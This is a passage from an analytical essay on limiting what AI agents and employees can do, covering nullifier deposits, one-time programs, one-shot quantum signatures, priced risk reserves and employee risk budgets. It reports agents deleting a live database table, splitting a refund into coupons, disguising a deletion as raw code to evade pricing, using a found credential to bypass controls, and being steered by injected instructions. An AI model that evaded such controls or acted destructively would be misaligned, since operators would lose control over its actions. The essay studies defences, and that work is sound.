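The secret is exposed only if somebody sees both points, and in a large network the two messages may reach different computers. *AetherWeave* (2026), a design for how computers in a network find each other, sets the limit high enough that violators' messages reach overlapping sets of witnesses. A computer may contact at most *s*√*n* others per round, where *n* is the size of the network and *s* is a chosen constant. With 10,000 computers and *s* = 3, the limit is 300. In a healthy network, the chance that a violator's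 secret stays hidden shrinks exponentially as *s*² grows.

The more serious weakness is that the violator also knows the secret. yAcademy's *Rate Limiting Nullifier (RLN) Review* (2023) pointed out that users can register a second identity, slash themselves and lose only the fees. The developers acknowledged the problem. In the deterrence condition from the first section, this reduces the penalty from a $5,000 deposit to whatever the contract keeps from the person who claims it. A commenter on the AI payment proposal raised a similar problem, in which a user obtains answers from the provider and then recovers the deposit by self-slashing before the provider claims its payment.

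Destroying part of the deposit makes self-slashing costly. Status, which gives users a quota of free transactions on its network, burns 50% to 100% of an offender's reputation points, called "Karma". If a contract burned half of a $5,000 deposit, a violator would lose at least $2,500 even if they claimed the rest before anyone else.

In Babylon's *Bitcoin Staking*, people vote on which blocks of transactions a blockchain should accept, and a voter who signs two different blocks for the same position leaks a secret key. According to the security firm Zellic, the system then burned 10% of the bitcoin behind that voter and returned the rest. Much of that bitcoin can come from other people who delegated it to the voter, so they lose money because of a signature they didn't make.

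Stigler's objection to flat penalties applies here too. yAcademy's reviewers noted that a user who sends a thousand extra messages loses the same deposit as one who sends a single extra message. The developers replied that the network can slash the user and cut them off immediately. That is a reasonable answer for chat spam, but an AI system could finish a thousand deletions before anybody claims the deposit.

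### Programs that run only once

If exposing the key after a second use would come too late, a designer can try to make the second use impossible. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed programs that run only once, on an input the user chooses. A company could put its signing key inside such a program and give the program to an agent. The agent could sign one payment and would learn nothing that helped it sign another.

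Ordinary software cannot limit how many times it is run. A program can delete itself after running, but the user can copy it first and run the copy. Encrypting it doesn't help, because the user can also copy whatever is needed to run it once.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore added a very simple piece of hardware, a memory device that holds two keys. The user asks for one of them, and the device releases it and permanently refuses to release the other. A one-time program combines many of these devices with a scrambled version of the software, known as a garbled circuit:

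1. The maker scrambles the program so that running it requires one key for each bit of the input. Every input bit has two possible keys, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. The maker stores each pair of keys in its own device.
3. The user chooses an input, takes the matching key from each device and runs the program.

The user can copy the scrambled software freely, but running it on a different input requires at least one key that a device will no longer release. The hardware only has to protect a bit that records whether the device has been used and keep the unread key from leaking.

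Even these simple devices never became standard in computers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in a blog post also called *One-Time Programs* (2022) that the hardware required by scientists "does not actually exist". In *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (2022), Green, Eldridge, Goel and colleagues looked for a substitute in the chips that protect passcodes on smartphones and cloud backups. These chips store a key behind a password and delete the key after too many wrong guesses.

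Their simplest construction gives each lockbox a password of 0 or 1 and allows one guess. Boxes that open with 0 hold the key for a 0 input, boxes that open with 1 hold the key for a 1 input, and the maker shuffles them. An honest user who wants the 0 key tries 0 on every box, which opens half of them and destroys the contents of the rest. A cheater who wants both keys has to guess which boxes are which. With ten boxes for each key, the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 184,756. Eldridge and colleagues found more efficient versions and concluded that one-time programs may be practical for small to modest inputs. They also warned that criminals could use them for ransomware that releases its decryption keys without contact with its makers.

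### Quantum keys that can sign only once

Quantum mechanics offers another way to prevent a signing key from being copied, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. In 2020 Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry proposed one-shot signatures, in which the secret key is a quantum state and signing destroys it. The public key and the finished signature are ordinary data, so only the signer needs a quantum computer. Even the person who created the key cannot produce two valid signatures for the same public key.

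Roughly speaking, the secret key is a combination of all the valid signatures for one public key. To sign a 0 or a 1, the signer measures the key's first quantum bit. If the result is not the bit being signed, the signer applies an operation that switches the rest of the state to the desired value. The signer then measures the rest, which leaves one valid signature and destroys the others.

Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) recount in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* that another researcher found a bug that appeared fatal in the original proposal's security proof. The proposal's authors retracted the proof, although nobody had found an actual attack. The original security argument also assumed an oracle, an ideal black box that everyone can query and nobody can look inside.

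Shmueli and Zhandry built a different scheme and proved it secure in two settings. With an oracle, the proof needs no further assumptions. Without one, it rests on three:

- Indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing.
- One-way functions exist.
- A problem called learning with errors, which amounts to solving linear equations with small random mistakes in them, is hard even for quantum computers.

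The first and second must hold in a stronger form than usual, against attackers with more computing time than cryptographers normally allow for.

Researchers have since made the keys much smaller. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (Huang and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) cuts the signing key from the order of λ⁴ qubits to λ², where λ sets the security level. At λ = 128, ignoring constant factors, the key shrinks from 268 million qubits to about 16,000. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) reduces the key size to the order of λ, but its proof relies on an oracle.

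These schemes are still far from use. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) worked out the quantum circuits in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*. At λ = 128, their formula gives a key of 32,896 qubits for signing a single bit, and the signer has to keep that state intact until signing. They left out the obfuscation that security requires because its overhead is still too large. Their simplified design also allows an attack in which someone prepares two secret keys for the same public key. They propose a partial remedy, but a secure version would need further protection.

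*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from signatures to whole programs. A provider could give a customer an AI model that runs only a fixed number of times on the customer's own quantum computer and that the customer could not reset to an earlier state. The quantum token hardly grows as the number of permitted runs increases. The security proof again relies on an oracle.

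### Counting uses is not judging them

Like single-use approvals, these designs treat harmful and harmless uses the same way. Designs that expose the key also impose no penalty for the first use, so a rate-limiting nullifier would not have penalized the PocketOS agent for its one call.

In Crapis and Buterin's scheme for AI payments, the mathematics can detect a user who spends a ticket twice, but not one who pays correctly and asks for help building a weapon. They therefore add a second deposit, which the provider can destroy but not keep when it decides that a query broke its rules. This removes the obvious motive for false accusations, and the blockchain records each forfeiture so that outsiders can see how often it happens. The arrangement is sensible, but it again depends on someone's judgment, in this case the provider's.

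Exposure works best where the harm consists of two conflicting statements, such as spending a coin twice or voting for two rival blocks. Some agent actions fit this pattern. For example, a company could tie each line to an invoice number, so that an agent signing two different payments for one invoice would expose the secret behind a deposit. Resending exactly the same payment would only reveal the same point again, leaving the deposit safe. But if the agent reworded the request, say by changing the memo line, the hash would change and the deposit would be lost. The agents tested by Xu and colleagues often repeated a payment after a lost reply, so many of the forfeitures could be for honest mistakes, and there would be no way to appeal them.

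The loss also depends on how hard it is to get another key. In DarkFi's *Rate-limit Nullifiers*, the network removes a slashed user, but the user can rejoin by registering a new key. If the deposit is small, being slashed costs the user little, and one owner can hold many keys at once.

Quantum keys have the same problem, because anyone with the right computer can generate as many one-shot keys as they like. A key therefore carries authority only if somebody grants it. Muraleedharan and colleagues describe a company using an ordinary signature to certify an agent's one-shot public key, which lets the agent sign one message on the company's behalf. As with approvals, certifying every new key automatically would remove the limit.

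## A risk reserve that runs down as an agent acts

A risk reserve is a finite allowance of risk that the operator gives the agent. Each consequential action reduces the reserve by an amount that depends on how much harm the action could do. As the reserve runs low, the agent can still take low-risk actions but not high-risk ones. Single-use approvals and one-time keys, by contrast, limit the number of actions regardless of how much harm each could do.

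*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) presents the most detailed version, the Actuarial Action Interface, which Chen built and tested on databases, refunds and travel bookings. A separate program classifies and prices each action the agent proposes, then checks whether the reserve can cover it.

### Seven classes of action

Every action falls into one of seven classes, each with a fixed safe substitute that the program carries out when the reserve is too low for the original action.

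| Class | Example | Safe substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Counting the rows in a table | None needed |
| Additive write | Adding a log entry | None needed |
| Small payment | Issuing a coupon below a set cap | None needed |
| Modifying write | Changing a customer's address | Work out the change and record it without applying it |
| Destructive | Deleting a table | Log the proposed deletion |
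| Large payment | Issuing a refund above the cap | Draft the payment for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Emailing a customer or booking a flight | Pause and hand the request to a person |

Actions in the first three classes use none of the reserve and proceed immediately, although reading draws on a separate allowance meant to protect privacy. If an action fits more than one class, the program assigns it to the one whose actions are hardest to undo. A bank transfer that also notifies the supplier counts as an external commitment, because the operator cannot cancel the supplier's side of the deal.

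The classes depend on what a tool does, so calling a deletion "archiving" should not change its class. The cap on small payments stays the same however large the reserve is. If it grew with the reserve, an operator with a big reserve could allow large refunds without drawing on the reserve.

### The price of an action

The price is the extra risk of carrying out the action compared with using the substitute. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out the mathematics:

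price = risk of the action − risk of the substitute + safety margin

If the action is less risky than the substitute, the difference counts as zero, so an agent cannot add to its reserve by taking safe actions. The contract has to name the substitute in advance, because an operator who could choose it after seeing the price would pick a risky one to make the difference look small.

The standard measure of risk in this design is

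risk = (1/γ) log E[exp(γ*L*)]

where *L* is the loss, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ sets how heavily large losses weigh. Suppose a deletion has a 10% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise does no harm. The average loss is $100. With γ = 0.005, the risk is 200 × log(0.9 + 0.1 × *e*⁵), or about $551. A smaller γ moves this towards the average of $100, and a larger one moves it towards the worst case of $1,000. If the substitute carries no risk, the agent needs $551 of reserve plus the safety margin.

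The measure also stays consistent over time. If one plan will look riskier than another tomorrow whatever happens in between, it looks riskier today. Some popular measures of extreme losses lack this property, and a program using them could reverse its ranking of two plans for no good reason.

### Quote, bind and commit

A proposal goes through three steps:

1. **Quote.** The program translates the agent's request into a standard form, looks up the substitute and calculates the price. Nothing changes yet.
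2. **Bind.** If the price fits within the remaining reserve, the program subtracts it and issues a signed token for that one action. The subtraction is indivisible, so two agents sharing a reserve cannot both spend the same part of it.
3. **Commit.** The component that holds the real credentials checks the token and carries out the action. If the data behind the quote has changed in the meantime, the token is void, and the program has to quote again or use the substitute.

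If the reserve is too small, the program carries out the substitute. In a second version of the design, it passes refused deletions, large payments and external commitments to a person. Each action the program takes reduces the reserve by the full amount set for it, even if the action turns out to be harmless. Chen restores none of that amount, so the reserve only goes down.

When a request is too garbled to classify, the program lists up to five actions the agent might plausibly have meant and treats the request as the one that would use the most of the reserve. If it finds none, it records the failure separately. Without this rule, a model that could not write a valid request would appear very safe.

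The payoff is a bound on losses. Suppose the operator wants to be 95% sure that 50 actions will not lose more than the reserve. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure evenly, each price has to cover its action's loss with probability 99.9%. The chance that any of the 50 prices falls short is then at most 50 × 0.1%, or 5%. If none does, the total loss cannot exceed the total of the prices, and the program never lets that total exceed the reserve. ("Loss" here means the extra loss compared with using the substitutes.)

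This argument is sound, but it depends entirely on the prices being accurate. The usual way to calibrate them assumes that future actions resemble past ones. An agent that changes its behavior in response to the prices breaks that assumption, as Chen acknowledges.

The bound also covers only actions that go through the program, so an agent that finds a working token, as the one at PocketOS did, could bypass it. Chen leaves the problem of stolen credentials to other defenses.

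### The authority frontier

The authority frontier is a curve that shows how much more an agent can do with a bigger reserve. For each reserve size, it gives the share of the agent's proposed authority that the program releases, averaged over many runs. Important actions can carry more weight than minor ones. If an agent proposes two actions of weight 1 and one of weight 2, and the reserve covers only the two actions of weight 1, the program has released half the proposed authority.

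Chen measured the frontier in four settings. The refund setting was a simulator with five customer-service scenarios. The retail and airline settings reused published recordings of GPT-4o working on τ-bench. In the database setting, three models worked without a gate on four clean-up and repair scenarios, and the program then replayed their 360 recorded runs at different reserves. Because each replay used the same proposals, any difference comes from the reserve and not from the models' randomness.

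| Setting | Average reserve to release everything | Reserve to release half | Reserve to release three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 520 | 289 | 651 |
| Retail | 400 | 576 | 876 |
| Airline | 1,032 | 1,014 | 2,150 |
| Database | 9,602 | 6,457 | Not reached |

The reserve needed to release half the authority varies 22-fold, from 289 to 6,457. The text on the database test gives a figure above 8,000, but it also reports that a reserve of 8,000 released 55% of the authority, so the table's figure is probably right. Chen attributes the order to how hard the worst actions are to undo, since a refund is easier to recover than a flight booking, and a deleted table may be impossible to recover.

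That explanation is plausible, but much of the spread comes from differences in scale. Dividing each figure by the average reserve needed to release everything gives 0.56 for refunds, 0.67 for the database, 0.98 for the airline and 1.44 for retail. The spread is then less than threefold, and the order is different. Retail exceeds 1 because a few conversations need much more than the average. The losses in the refund simulator are also invented, and different ones would change the 22-fold figure.

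The shape of each curve is more useful to an operator. In the database replays, the average loss was zero with reserves up to 5,250, $227 at 6,250, and $947 at 6,500, where 53% of runs included a destructive action. With no gate, it was about $1,075. Raising the reserve by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, therefore quadrupled the loss. The airline curve has a similar step between reserves of 500 and 750, where the estimated loss rose from 25 to 356 because the reserve became large enough to allow flight bookings.

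The best evidence that pricing beats a simple rule comes from the refund simulator, which also counts the cost of wrongly refusing a customer. A fixed cap on each action released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287, while a reserve of 700 released 77% with an average loss of $147. However, the comparison covered only five scenarios.

### Three models and a live database

Chen also ran gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a live database, with two tasks and five random seeds for each combination. In the first task, the agent had to retire a table that looked unused but that other things depended on, and in the second, it had to clean up rows marked as out of date. Without the gate, the first task led to a loss of $1,350 and the second to a loss of $700.

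With a reserve of 500, the program prevented the loss in all 30 runs. Deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,359, and cleaning up the rows also required far more than 500, so the result mainly shows that the software subtracts correctly. In one of the 30 runs, a call to the model's provider failed, which makes that run weaker evidence.

A reserve of 6,500 was large enough to cover the deletion. Both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs, while DeepSeek deleted it in two and never proposed the deletion in the other three. The program applied the same limits to all three models, so the difference came from their choices. With only five runs per model, though, a gap of that size between any two models could be chance.

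The study also counted how many further priced actions an agent proposed after its first refusal, which Chen calls the Underwriting Persistence Index. These are the averages with a reserve of 500:

| Task | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire a table | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Clean up rows | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so the index does not measure a stable trait. Even the averages furthest apart have overlapping intervals, and the failed call occurred in one of the five runs that produced gpt-4.1-mini's 1.0.

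The index is also hard to interpret because it counts any later proposal that has a price. An agent that ignores a refusal and asks for the same deletion again scores the same as one that suggests a smaller, more careful change, which is what the operator would want. Somebody would have to read the proposals to tell the two apart.

A refusal doesn't reduce the reserve, so the agent can keep requesting actions after being refused. A later system, described in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), also gives the agent a shared risk budget, but its program allows only a few alternative actions after a refusal (three, for example) and then ends the task.

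Whether a person hears about a refusal depends on the class of the action. In the version that passes serious refusals to people, the table task produced 1.8 to 3.0 requests for human review per run, depending on the model. The row task produced none, because cleaning up rows counts as a modifying write, and the system replaces a refused modifying write with a record of the change. An operator who looked only at the requests would not know that an agent had repeatedly tried to do $700 of damage.

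### Ten coupons and one refund

Charging actions against a reserve gives an agent a reason to split them. Under the first version of the rules, a $500 refund required 675 from the reserve, so a reserve of 500 could not cover it. But coupons of up to $50 required nothing from the reserve, so an agent could give away the same $500 as ten $50 coupons.

Designers of payment systems for agents face the same problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, warns that an agent can exceed what the user intended by repeating or splitting payments, even when each payment is valid.

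The fix is to price the running total. If *E* is the total given away so far, the reserve must cover

1.5(*E* − 50)

or nothing while *E* is below 50. One $500 refund costs 1.5 × 450 = 675. With ten coupons, the first is free and each of the other nine raises the total price by 1.5 × 50 = 75, which also comes to 675.

To prove this in general, let Φ(*E*) be the charge for a total *E*. Each action is charged the value of Φ after it minus the value before it. When these differences are added, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value minus the initial one, so the total charge doesn't depend on the number of steps.

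Equal prices do not fully solve the problem. With a reserve of 500, the agent could issue the free coupon and six more for 450 before the reserve was too low for another. It would have given away $350, whereas the program would have refused the single refund entirely. Chen therefore adds a second rule that the program must price a whole bundle before allowing any part of it. The ten coupons are priced at 675 together, so the program refuses them all. This works only if the program can recognize a bundle. An agent that plans the coupons one at a time would presumably still get seven of them through.

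The proof assumes that harm depends only on the total. If the program counts how much data the agent deletes, it may treat deleting a database and then its only backup as no worse than deleting two unrelated files of the same sizes. The total also has to carry over when the agent opens a new session, uses another company account or relabels the action. Otherwise, the agent can start a new total and split its actions as before.

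In another test, an agent sent a table deletion as raw database code through a general-purpose tool. The program classified it as an ordinary external message and set the deduction from the reserve at 230 instead of 1,000. The reserve held 500, so the deletion went ahead. Requiring the program to read the code before setting the deduction fixed this, but only for the patterns in the test.

RATION, a system built mainly by researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University, provides independent evidence that totals matter. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent tricked by hidden instructions into restarting a service again and again. The agent has permission for each restart, but the repeated restarts keep the service offline. On AgentDyn, one of the paper's four benchmarks, such attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time with no defense. Rules on single actions,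 taken from the user's request, cut this to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals cut it to 9.1%.

RATION also has softer limits, based on how many actions similar tasks needed in the past. When an agent reaches one, the program prompts it to reconsider and then raises the limit by half. This avoids constant interruptions, but after five interventions the limit is 7.6 times its original value. A persistent agent can therefore keep acting under a soft limit long after it would have used up a fixed reserve.

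### Operators who game the contract

The operator can also have a reason to avoid the prices. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) assumes that the operator pays them in money to an insurer and wants to pay as little as possible. It considers five tricks the operator could use to pay less. The rules above already deal with two of them: splitting an action within one running total, and choosing the substitute after seeing the price. The other three need new rules.

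An operator might spread actions over several running totals to avoid charges. Suppose each session has its own total, with no charge on the first $100 of refunds. The operator could then give out $100 in each of ten sessions and pay nothing. If the insurer instead combines all the sessions and charges 50% of the total, the operator pays $500 however it divides the $1,000 of refunds, because the charge depends only on the total. This assumes the insurer knows which sessions, accounts or companies belong to the same operator, which is difficult to establish.

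The operator might also choose a model that often writes invalid requests. If these count as safe and cost nothing, failing is cheaper than succeeding whenever

average price > value of the action + cost of the failure

Chen gives an example in which an action has an average price of 7,131 and a value of 1,350, and a failure costs 500. The operator loses 5,781 per action with a reliable model, but only 500 with a model whose every request is invalid. A fee of about 5,281 for each invalid request would make the two losses equal. The example uses a pilot in which the model Kimi-K2.5 failed in all six runs. In a larger test, 35.6% of its requests were invalid. At that rate, the operator would lose about 3,900 per action, which is still less than with the reliable model.

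The rule against free failures is sensible, but the example is strange because its prices are far above what the actions are worth to the operator. An operator who loses money on every successful action would do better to switch the agent off.

Finally, the operator might declare a reliable model, get a lower rate, and then use a cheaper, less reliable one. If the lie saves $200 and the insurer detects it 30% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $200 / 0.3, or about $667, to deter it. This is the same deterrence condition that the first section applied to a deletion.

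With all these rules in place, Chen proves that an honest operator does at least as well as one using any combination of the five tricks. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The insurer can tell which sessions, accounts and agents are under common control.
- Every profitable lie about the model has some chance of detection. If the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough.
- The operator uses one model for the whole period, and any change counts as a new declaration.
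- The contract leaves the operator no worse off than going without it.

A sixth trick remains open to the operator. If it helps choose the actions used to calibrate the prices, it could supply mostly harmless ones to lower later prices. Chen suggests that the insurer keep its own separate sample for calibration. This trick matters more than the other five because the bound on losses also depends on those prices. The theorem is about the operator's incentives, so it doesn't rule out mistakes by the agent, such as deleting the wrong table, even when the operator has no reason to cheat.

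### A large enough reserve buys the disaster

A reserve limits only the total, so an agent can divide it among actions in any way. Suppose an operator expects a month of small changes that each use 125, and provides a reserve of 6,500, enough for 52 of them. That reserve also covers one table deletion, which uses 6,359. The agent can therefore delete a table on the first day, even though the operator never decided to allow it.

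The design lets an operator keep a separate reserve for each category of action, which would help. Deletions could have their own reserve, set below the amount a single serious deletion would use up, so that every serious deletion would go to the substitute or to a person. The reserve would then work like an ordinary approval requirement, which is probably right for the few actions that could ruin a company. Reserves make more sense for the many medium-sized actions that nobody has time to approve one by one.

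Pan and colleagues found the same trade-off in their system. Larger budgets let agents complete more useful work but also let more harmful steps through. Removing the budget reduced safety more than removing any other component. With GPT-5.2, attacks that put malicious instructions directly into the prompt succeeded 48% of the time with the budget and 81% without it.

Prices can be too high or too low. In the live test, the price of deleting the table was almost five times the actual loss. High prices make the bound on losses more believable, but the program also refuses many actions the operator would have allowed. Prices that are too low are more dangerous, and they are most likely for rare disasters, where there is little experience to calibrate them.

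Classifying actions is no easier. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a program scored how reversible each action was by looking for steps that would undo it, and blocked actions with low scores. Task success improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of task. Task success is a poor measure of how much harm the program prevented, but operators will be tempted to turn off a guard that often makes agents worse at their work.

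The agent bears a cost only in a weak sense, because the reserve belongs to the operator and the agent loses only the authority to do other things later. That lost authority is *V* in the deterrence condition. It could lead an agent with a lot of work ahead to save the reserve, much as an employee might save a limited supply of risk points. None of the tests measured whether an agent held back for this reason, and Du and colleagues assume that agents "are not themselves deterred by real-world consequences".

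Chen doesn't claim that pricing makes an agent behave better, and gives reasons it might not. If there is no safer way to do a job, the agent can only stop. Pricing may also lead the agent to choose an action that has a low price now but causes a larger loss later.

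## Risk points for employees

Security researchers designed risk budgets for employees well before anyone tried them on AI agents. A risk budget gives an employee a reserve, and the employer can pay them for whatever is left over. In at least one experiment, people made far fewer risky choices when they had a budget, although it is hard to say how much of the drop the budget caused.

### Tokens for secret documents

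The US government gives each classified document a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and each person a clearance. Roughly speaking, a person needs the right clearance to read even one document at a given level, and can then read any number of them. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reviewed this system in *Horizontal Integration* and found that frustrated military users were working around it. The Washington Times (2004) reported that people gave documents too low a level so they could carry them between meetings. Images from Predator drones had no classification, and troops protected them with improvised rules.

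JASON thought the government had the wrong goal and should instead decide how much risk to accept, then share as much information as that allows. Secrecy News' *JASON PANEL CALLS FOR "RADICAL CHANGE" OF CLASSIFICATION SYSTEM* (2004) quotes the panel's view that the country can tolerate losing some number of secret documents a year, since with a limit of zero "all operations stop".

*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) describes three stages for controlling the risk of access to documents: measure the risk of each kind of access, cap the risk on any one document, and cap the total risk by limiting how many tokens exist. One token stands for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. A paper copy would require more tokens, because the holder can lose it or pass it on. The person who wants the document would spend tokens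 equal to the probability of harm multiplied by the damage. Tokens would start at the top of the organization and pass down through its units, and staff could also ask managers for more.

The Pentagon does not appear to have issued any tokens. J. William Leonard, who ran the federal office that oversees classification, broadly agreed with JASON's criticism but said that rule changes after September 11 already let agencies share secrets in emergencies. JASON had not worked out how to calculate a token's price, and Secrecy News noted that the panel had not analyzed the obstacles to adoption either. Three years later, Molloy and colleagues listed questions that still needed answers before an organization could use such a system, including how to divide up the tokens.

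### IBM's line of risk credit

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, supplied much of the missing arithmetic. The group, from IBM and the US Department of Defense, defined

risk = value of the information × probability of a leak

and set two boundaries. The system allows any access with a risk below the soft boundary and refuses any with a risk above the hard one. Between the two, employees can have the document, but they pay for the excess over the soft boundary out of a personal line of risk credit.

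The probability of a leak combines the chance of deliberate disclosure with the chance of a slip of the tongue. Deliberate disclosure becomes more likely as the document's level rises above the reader's clearance. Slips count for more when the reader has little need for the information. The group's sample settings have ten levels, and a document at one level is worth ten times as much as one at the level below.

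The table applies those settings to a level 5 document worth 100,000 units of damage and leaves out slips of the tongue. Suppose the soft boundary is 10,000 and the hard boundary is 50,000.

| Reader's clearance | Chance of a deliberate leak | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 5.6% | 5,600 | Free access |
| Level 4 | 20.9% | 20,900 | Access for 10,900 |
| Level 3 | Almost 100% | 100,000 | No access |

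Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are guesses. They argue that every access rule depends on guesses about how people will behave, and that they have at least put numbers on theirs.

The organization fixes the total risk it will accept and divides it among its employees. Cheng and colleagues left open how to divide it, but suggested that managers periodically compare each employee's results with the risk that employee has spent, reward those who did well, and adjust the credit lines.

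The soft boundary would let a reader with level 5 clearance read a thousand such documents, with a combined risk of 5.6 million, without spending any points. Cheng and colleagues state that the organization's total risk stays below the sum of the credit lines, but this is true only if the system deducts points for the full risk of every access. Their prototype deducted the full estimated risk of each query an employee ran. It was part of System S, an experimental IBM system for analyzing large streams of data, and the design does not appear to have gone into regular use.

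### Forty students and five screensavers

In 2009 Liu, Wang and Camp pointed out in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives* that nobody had tested IBM's design on users, and they ran an experiment on a simpler one. They were interested in employees who mean no harm but take risks because the harm falls on their employer. For example, an employee who wants a screensaver might download it from an infected site and bring a virus into the company.

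Forty undergraduates at Indiana University, most in their first year and none majoring in information security, were randomly assigned to two groups of 20. Each participant had to find five screensavers (an animal, a nature scene, a sport, space and a flower) on five different websites and take a screenshot of each. Whenever a participant opened a site that the security company McAfee rated as dangerous, a browser extension displayed a warning and asked whether to continue.

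One group also had a risk budget. Its warnings had the same text plus a price, which the software picked at random between 10 and 20 points. Finishing the task earned $10 and a bonus of

$10 × (budget − points spent) / budget

In the study's example, saving 20 points earns $2. That implies a budget of 100 points, so each risky visit cost the participant between $1 and $2. Anyone who ran out of points or failed to finish got nothing.

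| | No budget | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings shown | 104 | 106 |
| Warnings passed | 81 (78%) | 11 (10%) |
| Average completion time | 5 min 45 s | 6 min |

Nobody in the budget group ran out of points, and the 11 risky visits used an average of 16 points each. Both groups opened about the same number of risky links. The budget seems to have changed how people responded to warnings, not how they searched.

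### Was it the budget?

Even with only 20 people in each group, a gap between 78% and 10% is unlikely to be luck. But the 78% depends partly on four participants in the no-budget group, who each passed more than seven warnings and so account for at least 32 of the 81 passed. The difference in time is much less certain, because one or two slow participants could add 15 seconds to an average.

The bigger problem is that the groups differed in more than the budget. The budget group saw a price on every warning, lost money with every risky visit, and stood to lose all its pay. A third group with no budget and a plain fee of $1.50 per visit would have helped to separate these effects. The 20 participants spent about 176 of their 2,000 points, so the experiment barely tested the budget as a limit and is mainly evidence about the effect of a charge.

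The experiment also made it easy for a charge to work. A student in the budget group who made four risky visits, the average in the other group, would have lost about $6. Avoiding that loss took around 15 seconds because many safe sites had screensavers, whereas an employee who needs one particular document has no such substitute. The software also caught every risky visit, so *p* in the deterrence condition was 1. The students presumably wanted the money, but an operator cannot assume that an AI agent does.

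### The employer has to pay up

Liu and colleagues also analyzed the budget as a game between an employee and an employer. Caution takes effort, so a rational employee who expects to be paid is careful only if

reward for careful work − reward for careless work > effort of being careful

The experiment easily met this condition. The employer must also want to pay, which is harder to achieve. Suppose a company expects $50 in damage from careless work and $10 from careful work. It has promised the employee $9 for careful work and $2 for careless work, and being careful takes $1 worth of effort. Each cell gives the company's result, then the employee's.

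| | Careless employee | Careful employee |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the money | −50, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Company pays | −52, 2 | −19, 8 |

The company is better off keeping the money whatever the employee does. An employee who expects this has no reason to be careful, so the company loses $50 and the employee gets nothing. Both would do better if the employee were careful and the company paid.

Liu and colleagues argue that repetition gives the company a reason to keep its promise, since employees who go unpaid will be careless next time. In this example, the company gains $9 by breaking its promise once and then loses $31 in every later round. If employees never trust it again, keeping the promise pays as long as the chance of another round is always at least 22.5%. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers set the payment formula in advance and the students did the task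 only once.

### Risks that people should take

A budget can also make people too cautious. In *Beyond Risk-Based Access Control*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2012) acknowledged that charging for risk discourages employees from taking risks their work requires. An analyst who earns a bonus for unspent points might leave a sensitive report unread even when it would help. Charging for every drastic action has the same drawback, as the first section illustrated with proper deletions.

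As a remedy, *Security Risk Management Using Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2011) uses separate mechanisms for the budget's two functions. One caps the total risk, and the other rewards employees for taking precautions, so they can still make a necessary access but have a reason to make it safely. The 2012 design also does not need an accurate estimate of each access's risk, which was the weakest part of the IBM scheme. Both papers report experiments with human participants that agreed with the theory.

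Hospitals have the opposite problem, because staff can often get access they wouldn't normally have without giving anything up. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals where staff could override a refusal if they decided they needed a patient's record. Overrides made up 17% of all record accesses, far too many for anyone to check, and 74% of staff had permission to use them.

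Salim and colleagues propose giving staff a limited budget of points and deducting some for every record they open, with a larger deduction for records outside their role. Because ordinary access also uses points, nobody can copy a whole database without spending any, as they could under IBM's design. But the scheme may conflict with a rule that Salim and colleagues accept, that "nothing must interfere with the delivery of care", because a doctor who runs out of points halfway through a night shift may be unable to open the next patient's record. The proposal is a model and does not include a trial on hospital staff.

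### Hoarding, trading and evasion

There is very little evidence on whether real people would hoard or trade risk points. The students in the 2009 experiment had nobody to trade with and finished in six minutes. Molloy and colleagues studied a market in tokens, but the traders were computer programs that made random bids within sensible limits. In their simulations, the ordinary clearance system delivered more benefit than the market but did much more harm and was more likely to end in a net loss.

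Molloy and colleagues expected real traders to abuse the market. A spy with outside money could save up tokens for one very damaging access, or someone could buy up the supply to keep colleagues from working. They suggested raising prices for anyone who accumulates tokens. That is hard to combine with a bonus for unspent points, because careful employees accumulate them too. An employer could avoid this problem by canceling leftover points when it pays the bonus.

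Evasion seems the most likely problem, since JASON found that people were already classifying documents too low under the old rules. Under IBM's scheme, doing so would also save them points. If somebody marked the level 5 document in the earlier example as level 4, the estimated risk for a reader with level 4 clearance would fall from 20,900 to about 540, and the charge from 10,900 to zero. An organization that charges for risk this way would need people who do not bear the charges to assign the labels.

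## A limited number of challenges

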